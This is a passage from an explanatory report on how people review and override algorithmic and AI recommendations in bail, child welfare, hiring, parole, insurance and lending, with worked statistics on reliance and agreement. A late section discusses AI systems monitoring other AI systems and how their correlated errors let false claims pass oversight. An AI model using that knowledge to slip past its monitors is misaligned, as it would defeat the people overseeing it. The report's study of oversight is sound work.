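Because assignment is random, both columns should contain about the same number of people who would not commit a crime on a signature bond. If 10 more of them received a signature bond in the second column, 10 fewer must have faced needless cash bail. We can calculate this difference without knowing how many people faced needless cash bail in either column. The recommendation also led to 20 fewer signature bonds for people who then committed a crime, so it prevented 30 errors in total.

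No defendant in the trial had their bail set by the algorithm alone, so its performance can only be estimated within a range. If the algorithm recommended cash bail and the judge granted a signature bond, the outcome shows whether cash bail would have been needless. When the judge instead demanded cash against the algorithm's recommendation, there is no record of how the defendant would have behaved on a signature bond, and the researchers had to allow for every possibility. The range is narrow when the judge and the algorithm mostly agree. It was narrower still in Dane County because, when the two disagreed, the algorithm's recommendation was usually the harsher one.

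The study analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases, and its main outcome was whether the defendant committed a new crime. Giving judges the algorithm's recommendation raised their agreement with it by 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change their error rate. An organisation that tracked only agreement could have mistaken the rise for an improvement in decisions. The algorithm alone would have imposed needless cash bail more often than the judges did, with no clear difference in how many future offenders it missed.

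Which system is better therefore depends on how bad each error is. The data clearly favour the judge alone over the algorithm alone if a needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new crime. Below that ratio the data don't settle the question, and they don't clearly favour the algorithm at any ratio the researchers tried. Llama 3, an open language model released in 2024, was also harsher than the judges when it made decisions from the same inputs.

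These are interim results from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present them as an illustration of the method. They also searched for the types of case in which judges should see or follow the recommendation. The rule they found selected only defendants with high scores on several risk measures. Using it to decide when to show the recommendation would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point.

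### Why the two bail studies can differ

Ben-Michael and colleagues found that an algorithm does worse than judges. They tested its recommendations as they stood, including the threshold at which it starts to recommend cash bail. Angelova and colleagues found that most judges do worse than an algorithm, but they moved the algorithm's threshold until it released as many people as the judge. Because of this difference, both findings could be true even of the same judge and the same algorithm.

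Suppose that 20 of 100 defendants would commit a crime if released. The algorithm recommends detaining 40 defendants, including 12 who would commit a crime. A judge detains 20, including 6 who would commit a crime.

| | Detained | Detained needlessly | Released, then offend | Total errors | Offending rate among released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm at its own threshold | 40 | 28 | 8 | 36 | 13.3% |
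| Judge | 20 | 14 | 14 | 28 | 17.5% |
| Algorithm at the judge's release rate | 20 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 15.0% |

The judge makes fewer errors than the algorithm does at its actual threshold, but only because that threshold is too harsh. With a threshold that matches the judge's release rate, the algorithm makes fewer errors than the judge. A court in this position should keep the algorithm's ranking and change the threshold.

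A threshold is a policy choice, and policymakers can set it far from existing practice. Kentucky's legislature set the threshold for its bail recommendation at 14 points. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, calculates that a threshold of 4 points would have matched how often judges already granted bail without money.

The studies also used different algorithms. Judges in the mid-Atlantic city in effect chose between release and detention, while some people in Dane County paid their cash bail and went free. Angelova and colleagues counted missed court dates as well as new arrests, though they found similar results for new arrests alone. Ben-Michael and colleagues report averages, which could hide a few judges who override well and many who don't.

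### Child-welfare screeners who saw wrong scores

A software fault gave researchers an unusual chance to see how people respond to bad recommendations. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff on a child-welfare hotline decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, software showed them a risk score from 1 to 20 for most calls. If the score for the risk that a child would have to leave home reached 18, the software labelled the investigation "mandatory", and staff needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

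For more than a year, the software calculated some of its inputs incorrectly, so staff sometimes saw the wrong score. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with what staff had done. Staff investigated 66% of all cases with a mandatory label, but only 57% of those that should not have had one. They therefore overrode 34% of all mandatory labels and 43% of the wrong ones, so they must have overridden less than 34% of the correct ones.

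Staff were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and about 30% of the others. Social workers then visited the investigated families and opened a case for more than half of those whose score had been too low, compared with 15% of the others in the same range. This second opinion supports the staff's choices, but only for families they chose to investigate, so the selective labels problem remains.

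"Wrong" here means the displayed score differed from the one the software should have produced. Even a correctly calculated score can be wrong about a child, and the study doesn't test whether staff notice that. The fault may also have been easier to catch than most AI errors because staff could look up the correct information in the county's records. They had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues say it is unclear whether people hired later would do as well.

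After the tool arrived, the share of high-scoring cases that staff investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This suggests that they used the score without following it blindly, rather than catching these errors by ignoring it.

### Hiring managers who made exceptions

Employers also lack some outcomes, since they never see how rejected applicants would have performed. Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for routine service jobs. An online test rated each applicant green (best), yellow or red (worst), and managers could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers counted an exception each time a manager hired an applicant over one with a better rating.

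The main measure of success was how long workers stayed, because half of them left within about three months and the firms paid for weeks of training. Introducing the test increased the time workers stayed by about 25%. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. When a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average, their hires stayed about 6% less time than hires by other managers at the same location with similar applicants.

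Hoffman and colleagues tested whether managers had good reasons for their exceptions, such as an unusually weak group of green applicants that month. They looked at applicants who were passed over but hired in a later month. If the exceptions had been wise, these applicants should have left sooner than the workers hired ahead of them. But green applicants passed over for a red one stayed about 14% longer than the red hires. Those passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer than the yellow hires, a difference that could be due to chance.

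The data don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have happened because a green applicant turned the job down. The pattern was similar in months with at least as many green applicants as hires, when refusals were less likely to explain the exceptions.

In this hiring study, managers with high exception rates got worse results, whereas bail judges' override rates did not indicate their skill. But this result can't show that every exception was a mistake. A firm that banned exceptions would lose the good ones too, and the researchers warn that managers' judgement may be worth more in complex jobs or where people work in teams.

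### Overrides that change the outcome

Some overrides work by changing what happens next. In Georgia, an algorithm gives people leaving prison on parole a score from 1 to 10 and recommends standard, high or specialised supervision. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 people whose scores were close to the cutoff between two supervision levels. Parole officers had raised the recommended level for 1,254 and lowered it for 941.

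Within three years, police arrested 55% of the people whose officers raised the level, 63% of those whose officers lowered it, and 62% of those whose officers followed the recommendation. These figures could reflect differences between the people, so the researchers used the random assignment of parolees to officers to estimate the effect of the overrides. Raising the level reduced re-arrests, while lowering it had no significant effect.

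This doesn't show that the officers predicted risk better than the algorithm, because closer supervision might have reduced re-arrests for anyone who received it. To test whether officers chose the right people, one would have to compare the results with those of giving the same amount of extra supervision to others, as Angelova and colleagues compared judges and the algorithm at the same release rate. The lenient overrides may be better evidence of good judgement, since they saved officers' time without a detectable rise in re-arrests.

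A lender has the same difficulty if its staff override a refusal by offering a smaller loan. If the borrower repays, the AI may still have been right that the borrower could not afford the original amount.

### Recommendations and blame

Reviewers may also follow or override a recommendation because of how a mistake would hurt them personally. Kentucky's judges could already learn each defendant's risk level, so the legislature's recommendation gave them no new information about the defendants. Albright argues that if judges cared only about information, the recommendation should not have changed their decisions.

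Lenient decisions increased greatly after a law required judges to consider defendants' risk levels. Part of the increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored the levels. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases and, after allowing for the rest, attributes a rise of 30% to 40% in lenient decisions to the recommendation itself. This estimate applies to defendants near the line between moderate and high risk.

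Albright's explanation is that a judge who followed the recommendation could share the blame with the legislature if a released defendant committed a crime. The study did not measure blame directly, and judges may instead have been doing what the legislature asked. But if the explanation is right, a recommendation to detain should make judges less willing to release defendants, because a judge who overrides it bears all of the risk.

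Uneven consequences for reviewers could make overrides worse in one direction, even if reviewers remain just as able to spot errors. At the lender, an employee who approves an applicant against the AI's advice may be blamed if the applicant defaults, but an employee who refuses a good applicant will probably never hear about it. Employees would then override too few of the AI's refusals and too many of its approvals, and the lender would not learn whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

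### Appeals as another source of labels

When a US health insurer refuses to pay for a treatment, the patient can appeal, and a reversal suggests that the refusal was wrong. Appeals therefore provide evidence about refusals, the decisions whose outcomes are missing in lending and bail. They provide almost no evidence about approvals, since patients don't appeal those. When a clinician overrides an AI's recommended denial, the treatment is approved, so no appeal will test the override.

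The reversal rate is also a poor estimate of how many denials are wrong. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, patients appeal 1,000 of the denials, and the insurer reverses 800. The reversal rate is 80%. If the appeal decisions are correct, the share of all denials that were wrong could be as low as 8%, if every unappealed denial was right, or as high as 98%, if every one was wrong.

Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high. But people who are very ill, or who don't know that they can appeal, may not do so even when their cases are strong. An appeal may also succeed because of a document that the first reviewer never saw, so a reversal doesn't always mean that the reviewer should have overridden the AI.

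The insurer could get a much better estimate by sending a random sample of the other 9,000 denials to the people who decide appeals. If they would reverse 45 out of 300, or 15%, then about 1,350 of the unappealed denials were wrong. Adding the 800 denials reversed on appeal gives 2,150 wrong denials, or 21.5% of all 10,000. The insurer could then calculate this rate separately for denials that the AI recommended and for those where staff overrode a recommended approval.

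A successful appeal also benefits the lender, because the applicant gets the loan and the lender can eventually see whether they repay it. Those applicants still differ from the ones who never appealed.

### Aims that the recorded outcome leaves out

All these studies score decisions by recorded outcomes, such as a new arrest or a resignation, but a reviewer may have had other aims. A judge might release a mother because her children have nobody else to look after them, knowing that she is slightly more likely than another defendant to miss a court date. Many people would call this a good decision, even though it counts as a bad override when measured by the misconduct rate.

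Angelova and colleagues reply that the law in the city they studied allows judges to consider only the risk of misconduct. They also checked whether some other aims could explain the results. When they weighted each type of misconduct by its cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. Within groups defined by race, age, education or seriousness of the charge, at least 74% did worse.

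Racial fairness didn't explain the results either. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm between the release rates of white and non-white defendants who posed the same risk. These tended to be the more accurate judges, so the others were not giving up accuracy for fairness. The checks can't rule out mercy towards people like the mother, whose reasons for release don't correspond to any recorded group. They show that most judges did badly at the task the law gave them, but not that their decisions were worse in every way that matters.

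Hoffman and colleagues considered a similar objection, that managers might accept shorter stays in return for more productive workers. In the six firms that recorded output per hour, they found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. The estimates were imprecise but ruled out a large benefit.

Interviews suggest that other aims are common. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people who work in or around the US pretrial system, many of them officers who prepare risk assessments for judges. They described changing the results for moral, political and professional reasons. In Virginia, an officer who formally overrides a recommendation must explain it in writing, but officers can also influence the score without leaving a record. For example, one risk factor is whether the defendant works at least 20 hours a week, and one officer said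 he cared only whether the job occupied the defendant's time, not whether the defendant paid taxes on the work.

Decisions like this affect the evidence as well as the defendant. If an officer interprets an answer generously and the score falls, the log shows that the algorithm recommended release and the judge agreed. A researcher would credit the algorithm with a choice that was partly the officer's, so the comparison between human and algorithm would be wrong. A court could reduce the problem by keeping the original answers along with any changes, and by letting reviewers record reasons other than risk for an override.

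## What overrides show about trust in the AI

How often staff override the AI does not necessarily show whether they trust it, because overrides are actions and trust is an attitude. A manager could be wrong to conclude that staff who override 2% of the AI's recommendations trust it, or that staff who override 40% don't.

### Trust, reliance and appropriate reliance

Many researchers use the definition of trust from Lee and See's 2004 paper on automation, "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the person is vulnerable and the outcome uncertain. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) quotes this definition and contrasts trust with reliance, which is what a person does with the advice. A log of acceptances and overrides records reliance, so someone has to ask the reviewer to learn about trust. Appropriate reliance is also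 behaviour, but measuring it requires the correct answers as well as the log.

Trust tends to increase reliance, but each can occur without the other. Suppose one of the lender's underwriters thinks the AI is badly built. To override it, she needs a written justification and a supervisor's signature, and she will have to answer for the loan if it goes bad. So she accepts 98% of its recommendations, and her log looks like that of someone who trusts the AI completely. Doctors may have a similar reason to go along with a system they distrust. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit.

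Suppose a loan officer thinks the AI is excellent. An applicant phones him to say she lost her job yesterday, so he refuses the loan although the AI recommended approval. He still believes the AI made the best decision it could from the application form. If he gets many such calls, his override rate will be high even though he trusts the AI. The lender could tell these overrides from real disagreements by adding "information the AI did not have" to the reasons staff can choose for an override.

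Surveys suggest that people's stated trust in an AI often doesn't match how they use it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants answered questions about how far they trusted an AI system and intended to rely on it. Their answers correlated at 0.43 with how often they followed its advice, and explained about 18% of the variation in how often they did so. Lee (2026), in *From Accuracy to Readiness*, points to working conditions as one cause. People who report low trust may still follow an AI under time pressure or because their organisation expects it, while those who report high trust may ignore it in critical cases.

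### Measuring over-reliance and under-reliance

The simplest measures of inappropriate reliance come from the detection and false-override rates:

over-reliance = 100% − detection rate,

under-reliance = false-override rate.

Over-reliance is 100% minus the detection rate, and under-reliance is the false-override rate. A high over-reliance figure doesn't show that the AI misled reviewers, because they might have made the same mistakes without it.

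Schemmer and colleagues get around this by having the reviewer record a first judgement before seeing the recommendation. They then count only the cases where the two disagree. Their two measures are

relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements changed to match a correct recommendation ÷ all cases with a wrong first judgement and a correct recommendation,

relative self-reliance = correct first judgements kept against a wrong recommendation ÷ all cases with a correct first judgement and a wrong recommendation.

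An ideal reviewer scores 100% on both. The table shows two hypothetical reviewers who each decide 100 loan applications, with an AI that is right on 80 of them.

| First judgement | AI | Final decision | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 40 | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 32 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 8 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 10 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |
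| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 10 |

| Measure | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 18% | 18% |
| Over-reliance | 10/20 = 50% | 10/20 = 50% |
| Under-reliance | 8/80 = 10% | 8/80 = 10% |
| Relative AI reliance | 32/40 = 80% | 0/8 = 0% |
| Relative self-reliance | 10/20 = 50% | 10/10 = 100% |
| Accuracy before seeing the AI | 60% | 82% |
| Final accuracy | 82% | 82% |

Reviewers C and D have the same results on the first three measures, but they respond to the AI very differently. D never changes a decision after seeing the AI's recommendation, so all of D's "over-reliance" consists of errors that D would have made anyway. C changes 42 decisions, 32 for the better and 10 for the worse. Without the recommendations, D's decisions would be no worse, but C would get 22 more applications wrong.

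The relative measures have gaps too. They leave out the ten applications that D and the AI both got wrong, which make up more than half of D's errors. They also need a first judgement, which many workplaces never record. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, add that a reviewer who has committed to a first answer may become attached to it. The measures could then fail to show how reviewers behave when they see the recommendation straight away.

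Researchers have not settled on one set of measures. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, of which 13 measured over-reliance, 8 under-reliance, 10 relative AI reliance and 9 relative self-reliance. Twenty of the 22 used people without expertise in the task or in AI, so there is much less evidence about professionals.

Reporting both relative measures is useful because a change that improves one can worsen the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples produced higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features of the case, but lower relative self-reliance than no explanation. Both estimates were imprecise. The examples seem to have made people more likely to follow the AI whether or not it was right, which an agreement rate would have shown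 only as an increase.

### Too much reliance, or reliance in the wrong cases

A reviewer can do badly by accepting too many recommendations, or by accepting a sensible number but choosing the wrong ones. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate the two with three scores. R is the expected score of a perfectly rational decision-maker. Rᵐ is the best expected score for someone who follows the AI exactly as often as the reviewer does. B is the score the reviewer actually achieves. Then

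reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ,

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ,

where Δ puts both losses on a common scale. The example below leaves it out and counts correct decisions.

Suppose an underwriter and the AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no applications, so exactly one of them is right each time. The AI is right on 80% of the 60 applications from salaried applicants and 30% of the 40 from self-employed applicants. The best policy is to follow the AI on the salaried applicants and override it on the self-employed ones, which gives 48 + 28 = 76 correct decisions.

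The underwriter follows the AI on 80 applications. Following it on all 60 salaried applicants and 20 of the self-employed would give the most correct decisions, 68. But the underwriter ignores the difference between the groups, follows the AI on 80% of each, and gets only 56 right. Of the 20 correct decisions missed out of a possible 76, 8 come from following the AI too often and 12 from following it in the wrong cases.

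Before overriding more often, the underwriter needs to learn that the AI is weak on self-employed applicants. Suppose a manager saw the excess acceptances and told the underwriter to override more. If the underwriter cut acceptances from 80 to 60 but still ignored the difference between the groups, the number of correct decisions would fall from 56 to 52. The AI is right on 60 of these 100 applications overall, so extra overrides chosen blindly would reverse more correct recommendations than wrong ones.

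Overriding an AI too often makes decisions less accurate, however skilled the reviewer is. Schoeffer and colleagues prove that if an AI is right on 90% of yes-or-no decisions, a reviewer who accepts fewer than 80% will always be less accurate than the AI alone. In general, the limit is an override rate of twice the AI's error rate. Above it, more than half of the overrides must be mistaken, because they outnumber the AI's errors by more than two to one. For the lender's escalated applications, where the AI errs on 24%, the limit is 48%.

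### How the override rate moves with the AI's confidence

Lee proposes the reliance slope, which is the acceptance rate for correct recommendations minus the acceptance rate for wrong ones. This equals the detection rate minus the false-override rate. It is 65 percentage points for the Shanghai pharmacists who reviewed a language model's prescription warnings, and zero for a reviewer who overrides at random.

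Calculating the slope requires knowing the right answers, but a lender can estimate it roughly from its log by comparing override rates at different levels of AI confidence. The table assumes a well-calibrated AI and equal numbers of applications in each confidence band. The first reviewer has Reviewer A's detection and false-override rates (75% and 5%) in every band. The other two ignore the case.

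| AI's confidence | Recommendations that are wrong | Discerning reviewer overrides | Random reviewer overrides | Blanket truster overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 45% | 36.5% | 22.5% | 2% |
| 60–70% | 35% | 29.5% | 22.5% | 2% |
| 70–80% | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2% |
| 80–90% | 15% | 15.5% | 22.5% | 2% |
| 90–100% | 5% | 8.5% | 22.5% | 2% |
| All | 25% | 22.5% | 22.5% | 2% |

Only discerning reviewers override the AI less often as its confidence rises. Reviewers who trust everything it decides have an override rate near zero at every confidence level, while those who distrust everything have a higher rate that also stays constant.

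However, reviewers who can see the confidence score can produce a slope without opening a file. A reviewer who overrode every recommendation below 60% confidence would have a very steep slope, but the AI is right on 55% of those applications, so the reviewer would be right on only 45%. The slope is better evidence if the software hides the score until the reviewer has decided.

A slope also doesn't prove that the reviewer trusts the AI, or even notices it. Reviewer D ignores the AI completely but has a reliance slope of 40 points, because D's own judgement agrees with correct recommendations more often than with wrong ones. Reviewer C, who relies heavily on the AI, has the same slope.

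A flat line also doesn't always mean that the reviewer is careless. The AI's confidence may be a poor guide to its errors, as it was in the audits of patient records by Chatrath and colleagues. Or the errors may follow no pattern that anyone could detect, in which case a flat line is the right response. Schemmer and colleagues note that people should then always follow an AI that does better than they do on average, and never follow one that does worse.

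### Doctors with a failing AI

A more direct test is to make the AI worse and see whether reviewers override it more. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, did this with 48 participants whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were right in the first block of ten sounds, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth.

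Half of the participants saw the recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. Psychologists call the second method cognitive forcing because it makes people think before they see the recommendation.

Participants were right on 81% of sounds in the first block and 58% in the last. In the last block they could be right only by overriding the AI, so their override rate and detection rate were also 58%. Their first-block accuracy implies an override rate of between 9% and 29% in that block. The override rate therefore at least doubled as the AI failed, but a perfect reviewer's would have risen from 10% to 100%.

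Participants' trust in the AI changed much less than their behaviour, falling from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. After the experiment, only 6 of the 48 reported without prompting that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did when asked directly about changes. Many were probably rejecting individual recommendations that sounded wrong without concluding that the system had broken down. A rising override rate in the log could therefore alert a hospital to a fault sooner than its doctors' reports would.

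The group that judged first did no better overall. In the last block it did worse, with 52% accuracy compared with 65% for the group that saw the AI first. Guessing would achieve about 52% on a yes-or-no question. These participants' first answers were no less accurate in the last block than earlier, so they must have given up many correct answers when the AI contradicted them. Their confidence in their first answers also fell during the experiment, sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led participants to doubt themselves before they doubted the AI.

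This result conflicts with earlier experiments. Raees and Papangelis list cognitive forcing among the methods that have improved appropriate reliance. The heart-sound trial was small, and its blocks always came in the same order, so tiredness may have affected the results. In the last block, the researchers also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as an extra sign of malfunction, so it is hard to say what caused the results there. A real AI would also rarely go from 90% right to always wrong within 40 cases. Still, the trial is a good reason not to assume that making a first judgement protects reviewers from a bad recommendation. The first judgement remains useful for measurement, because without it nobody could have seen that participants were abandoning correct answers.

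Experience seems to help only partly. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives figures for the mammogram experiment that the EDPS cites. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. But in the heart-sound trial, experience made no difference to the results.

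Experts can also rely too little on AI. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severely narrowed valve. The AI gave a high probability to every severe case. The cardiologists' misdiagnosis rate was 20.6% without the AI and only slightly lower with it. Most of their errors involved a less obvious form of the disease, and these errors persisted even though the AI indicated the correct diagnosis. The AI also flagged some moderate cases, so treating every flagged case as severe would have produced errors too.

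### Assistance when the AI is right and when it is wrong

In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI systems alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. People were more likely to improve the result when they were better at the task than the AI. Newer experiments have looked for ways people can improve the result even when the AI is better overall.

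*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI with people recruited online at judging whether 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate. The AI was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and the majority vote of several people was right on 80.6%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, the people were right on 71.3% and the AI on 60.5%. Using the people's judgments for only those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%.

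The researchers then tested nine ways of helping people with the difficult sentences. The best was to show only the search results and quotations the AI had found, without its reasoning or verdict. When the AI's hidden verdict was right, this raised individual accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy was 64.0%, compared with 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding the reasoning and the verdict raised accuracy to 86% when the AI was right but made people significantly less accurate than unassisted raters when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

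The combined system reached 91.3% when it used majority votes from people who saw only the evidence. That required several people for each difficult sentence, so a lender would have to decide whether a similar gain was worth paying several underwriters to read each escalated file.

Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much smaller gains across a wider range of questions, including science, long texts and deception. The AI, GPT-5-mini, was right on 68.9% of the test questions, while the people's majority vote was right on 49.9%. Sending selected questions to people raised accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, an effect the study was too small to detect reliably. The AI was wrong and the people right on only 8.9% of questions, and the AI's confidence did not predict well which questions those were.

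On 122 of the questions where the AI was least confident, people's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3% when they saw its two most likely answers with explanations. That was just above the AI's own accuracy of 37.7%. The gain was 17.4 points where the AI was right, but the 5.3-point gain where it was wrong was not statistically significant.

This difference doesn't establish over-reliance, though Xu and colleagues interpret it that way. The figures imply that, with the AI, people got about eight more questions right where it was correct and about four more where it was wrong. Jain and colleagues use a stricter test, under which people over-rely only if a wrong AI makes them less accurate than they would have been alone. By that test, there was no over-reliance here. The gain may have been smaller where the AI was wrong because those questions are hard for everyone, and a correct suggestion is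 bound to help more than a wrong one. Xu and colleagues' qualitative analysis provides better evidence of over-reliance. It found that people tended to fix on the AI's first suggestion and discount the second, even when the second was correct.

Total accuracy can also improve without anyone becoming better at spotting errors. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations to an AI's advice increased appropriate reliance by 2 to 4 points. But participants overrode 37.7% of wrong recommendations with explanations and 40.0% without, not a clear difference. If an AI is usually right, anything that makes people follow it more often will tend to raise the share of correct decisions. An organisation testing a new review screen should therefore report results separately for correct and wrong recommendations.

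An organization may also have to repeat the test as its staff gain experience. When Jain and colleagues later returned to the same pool of raters, average accuracy without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Showing raters the AI's evidence no longer made a detectable difference, and showing them its full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone.

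## When agreement between reviewer and AI is evidence

When a reviewer accepts an AI's recommendation, it is tempting to conclude that two judges have reached the same decision, so it is probably right. Set out in full, the argument is:

1. The reviewer agrees with the AI.
2. The reviewer is competent, so their own judgement is right more often than a coin toss.
3. The reviewer judged the case independently of the AI.
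4. Therefore, the recommendation is more likely to be right than if nobody had reviewed it.

Agreement between a reviewer and an AI is very weak evidence unless the reviewer judged the case independently of the AI. An organisation can log agreement and test reviewers' competence before appointing them, but an ordinary log contains almost no information about independence.

### How copying weakens agreement

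The lender's AI is right on 76% of the 1,500 applications it escalates. Suppose an underwriter decides them without seeing the recommendations and is right 80% of the time, whether or not the AI is. On a yes-or-no decision, the two agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.76 × 0.80 + 0.24 × 0.20 = 0.608 + 0.048 = 65.6%.

When the reviewer and the AI agree, the AI is right in 0.608 ÷ 0.656 = 92.7% of cases, compared with 76% of cases overall. Agreement is therefore strong evidence that a recommendation is right.

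Now suppose the underwriter sees the recommendations, copies them in 70% of cases and judges the rest independently. Agreement rises to 0.70 + 0.30 × 0.656 = 89.7%, but the AI is right in only (0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.608) ÷ 0.897 = 79.7% of the cases where the two agree.

| Share of cases copied | Agreement rate | AI right where they agree | Underwriter's final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 65.6% | 92.7% | 80.0% |
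| 30% | 75.9% | 86.1% | 78.8% |
| 70% | 89.7% | 79.7% | 77.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 76.0% | 76.0% |

As the underwriter copies the AI more often, the agreement rate rises and each agreement becomes weaker evidence. Final accuracy changes much less, so a lender that audited only final decisions might not notice the copying.

The detection rate (d) and the false-override rate (f) explain why. Before any review, the odds that the AI is right are 76 to 24, or about 3.2 to 1. Agreement multiplies those odds by (1 − f) ÷ (1 − d). For the independent underwriter, d is 80% and f is 20%, so the odds quadruple. If the underwriter instead copies the AI's decision in 70% of cases, f falls to 6%, but d falls to 24%, so agreement multiplies the odds by only 1.24.

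The reviewer's competence matters too, because agreement from someone who decides at random is no evidence that the AI is right. But an underwriter who is right only 60% of the time and never copies the AI provides better evidence than one whose own judgements are right 80% of the time but who copies the AI in 70% of cases. When the less accurate underwriter agrees with the AI, the AI is right 82.6% of the time.

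Independent agreement is stronger evidence when there are more than two possible answers, because a reviewer and an AI that are both wrong may give different wrong answers. Suppose the decision is a risk rating with five levels, the accuracies are the same, and the errors of each are spread evenly over the four wrong levels. The AI would then be right in 98.1% of the cases where they agree.

### Shared blind spots

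Independence means the underwriter errs equally often on the applications the AI gets right and the ones it gets wrong. Hiding the AI's recommendation prevents copying but doesn't guarantee independence. A well-forged payslip may fool both the AI and the underwriter. They may also find the same cases hard, as the doctors and the AI did in the ultrasound study.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026), a study of AI systems that check other AI systems, uses the term false agreement for cases where two overseers both accept a false claim. The rate of false agreement is at most the error rate of the more accurate overseer, and at least the product of the two error rates unless the overseers tend to err on different cases. For the lender's AI and the independent underwriter, with error rates of 24% and 20%, those limits are 20% and 4.8%. The table keeps both error rates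 fixed and varies how much the errors overlap.

| Applications both get wrong | Agreement rate | AI right where they agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 56.0% | 100% |
| 4.8% (independent errors) | 65.6% | 92.7% |
| 12% | 80.0% | 85.0% |
| 20% | 96.0% | 79.2% |

In the bottom row, the AI is also wrong on every application the underwriter gets wrong. This underwriter copied none of the AI's decisions, but agreement is slightly weaker evidence here than it was with the underwriter who copied 70% of cases.

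The lender can audit first judgements to check whether underwriters and the AI tend to err on the same applications. If underwriters err on 20% of the applications the AI got right but 50% of those it got wrong, the lender should give their agreement with the AI less weight.

Replacing the underwriter with a second AI might not help. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that language models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* also tested probes, which assess a claim from a model's internal activity instead of its written answer. Probes reduced false agreement from 13.3% to 9.1% of false claims, but only because they were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers (0.28 against 0.25).

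### Chance agreement and Cohen's kappa

Two raters can agree often without looking at any files. If each approves 95% of applications at random, both approve 90.25% and both refuse 0.25%, so they agree 90.5% of the time. Cohen's kappa, the measure that Cho and colleagues used for their judges of drug alerts, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (100% − chance agreement).

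Chance agreement is the rate expected if both raters kept their own approval rates but chose which cases to approve at random. The random pair's kappa is therefore zero. Two careful underwriters who are each right on 95% of applications, with independent errors, also agree 90.5% of the time. But if half of the applications deserve approval, each underwriter approves half of all applications, so chance agreement is 50% and their kappa is 0.81.

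Kappa still depends on the mix of cases. If 95% of applications deserved approval, the careful pair would be just as accurate and still agree 90.5% of the time, but their kappa would fall to 0.45. A lender therefore shouldn't use kappa to compare a branch that gets mostly easy approvals with one that gets difficult applications.

More seriously, kappa doesn't correct for copying. Suppose half of the lender's escalated applications deserve approval and both judges' errors are evenly split between wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Kappa is 0.31 for the independent underwriter and 0.79 for the one who copies 70% of cases. A manager who knew only these figures would probably prefer the second underwriter.

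Kappa also doesn't distinguish agreement on right answers from agreement on wrong ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* proposes a chance-adjusted measure based on the overlap in two models' mistakes. This is closer to what the lender needs to know, but unlike kappa, it can be calculated only if the right answers are known.

### Before and after the recommendation

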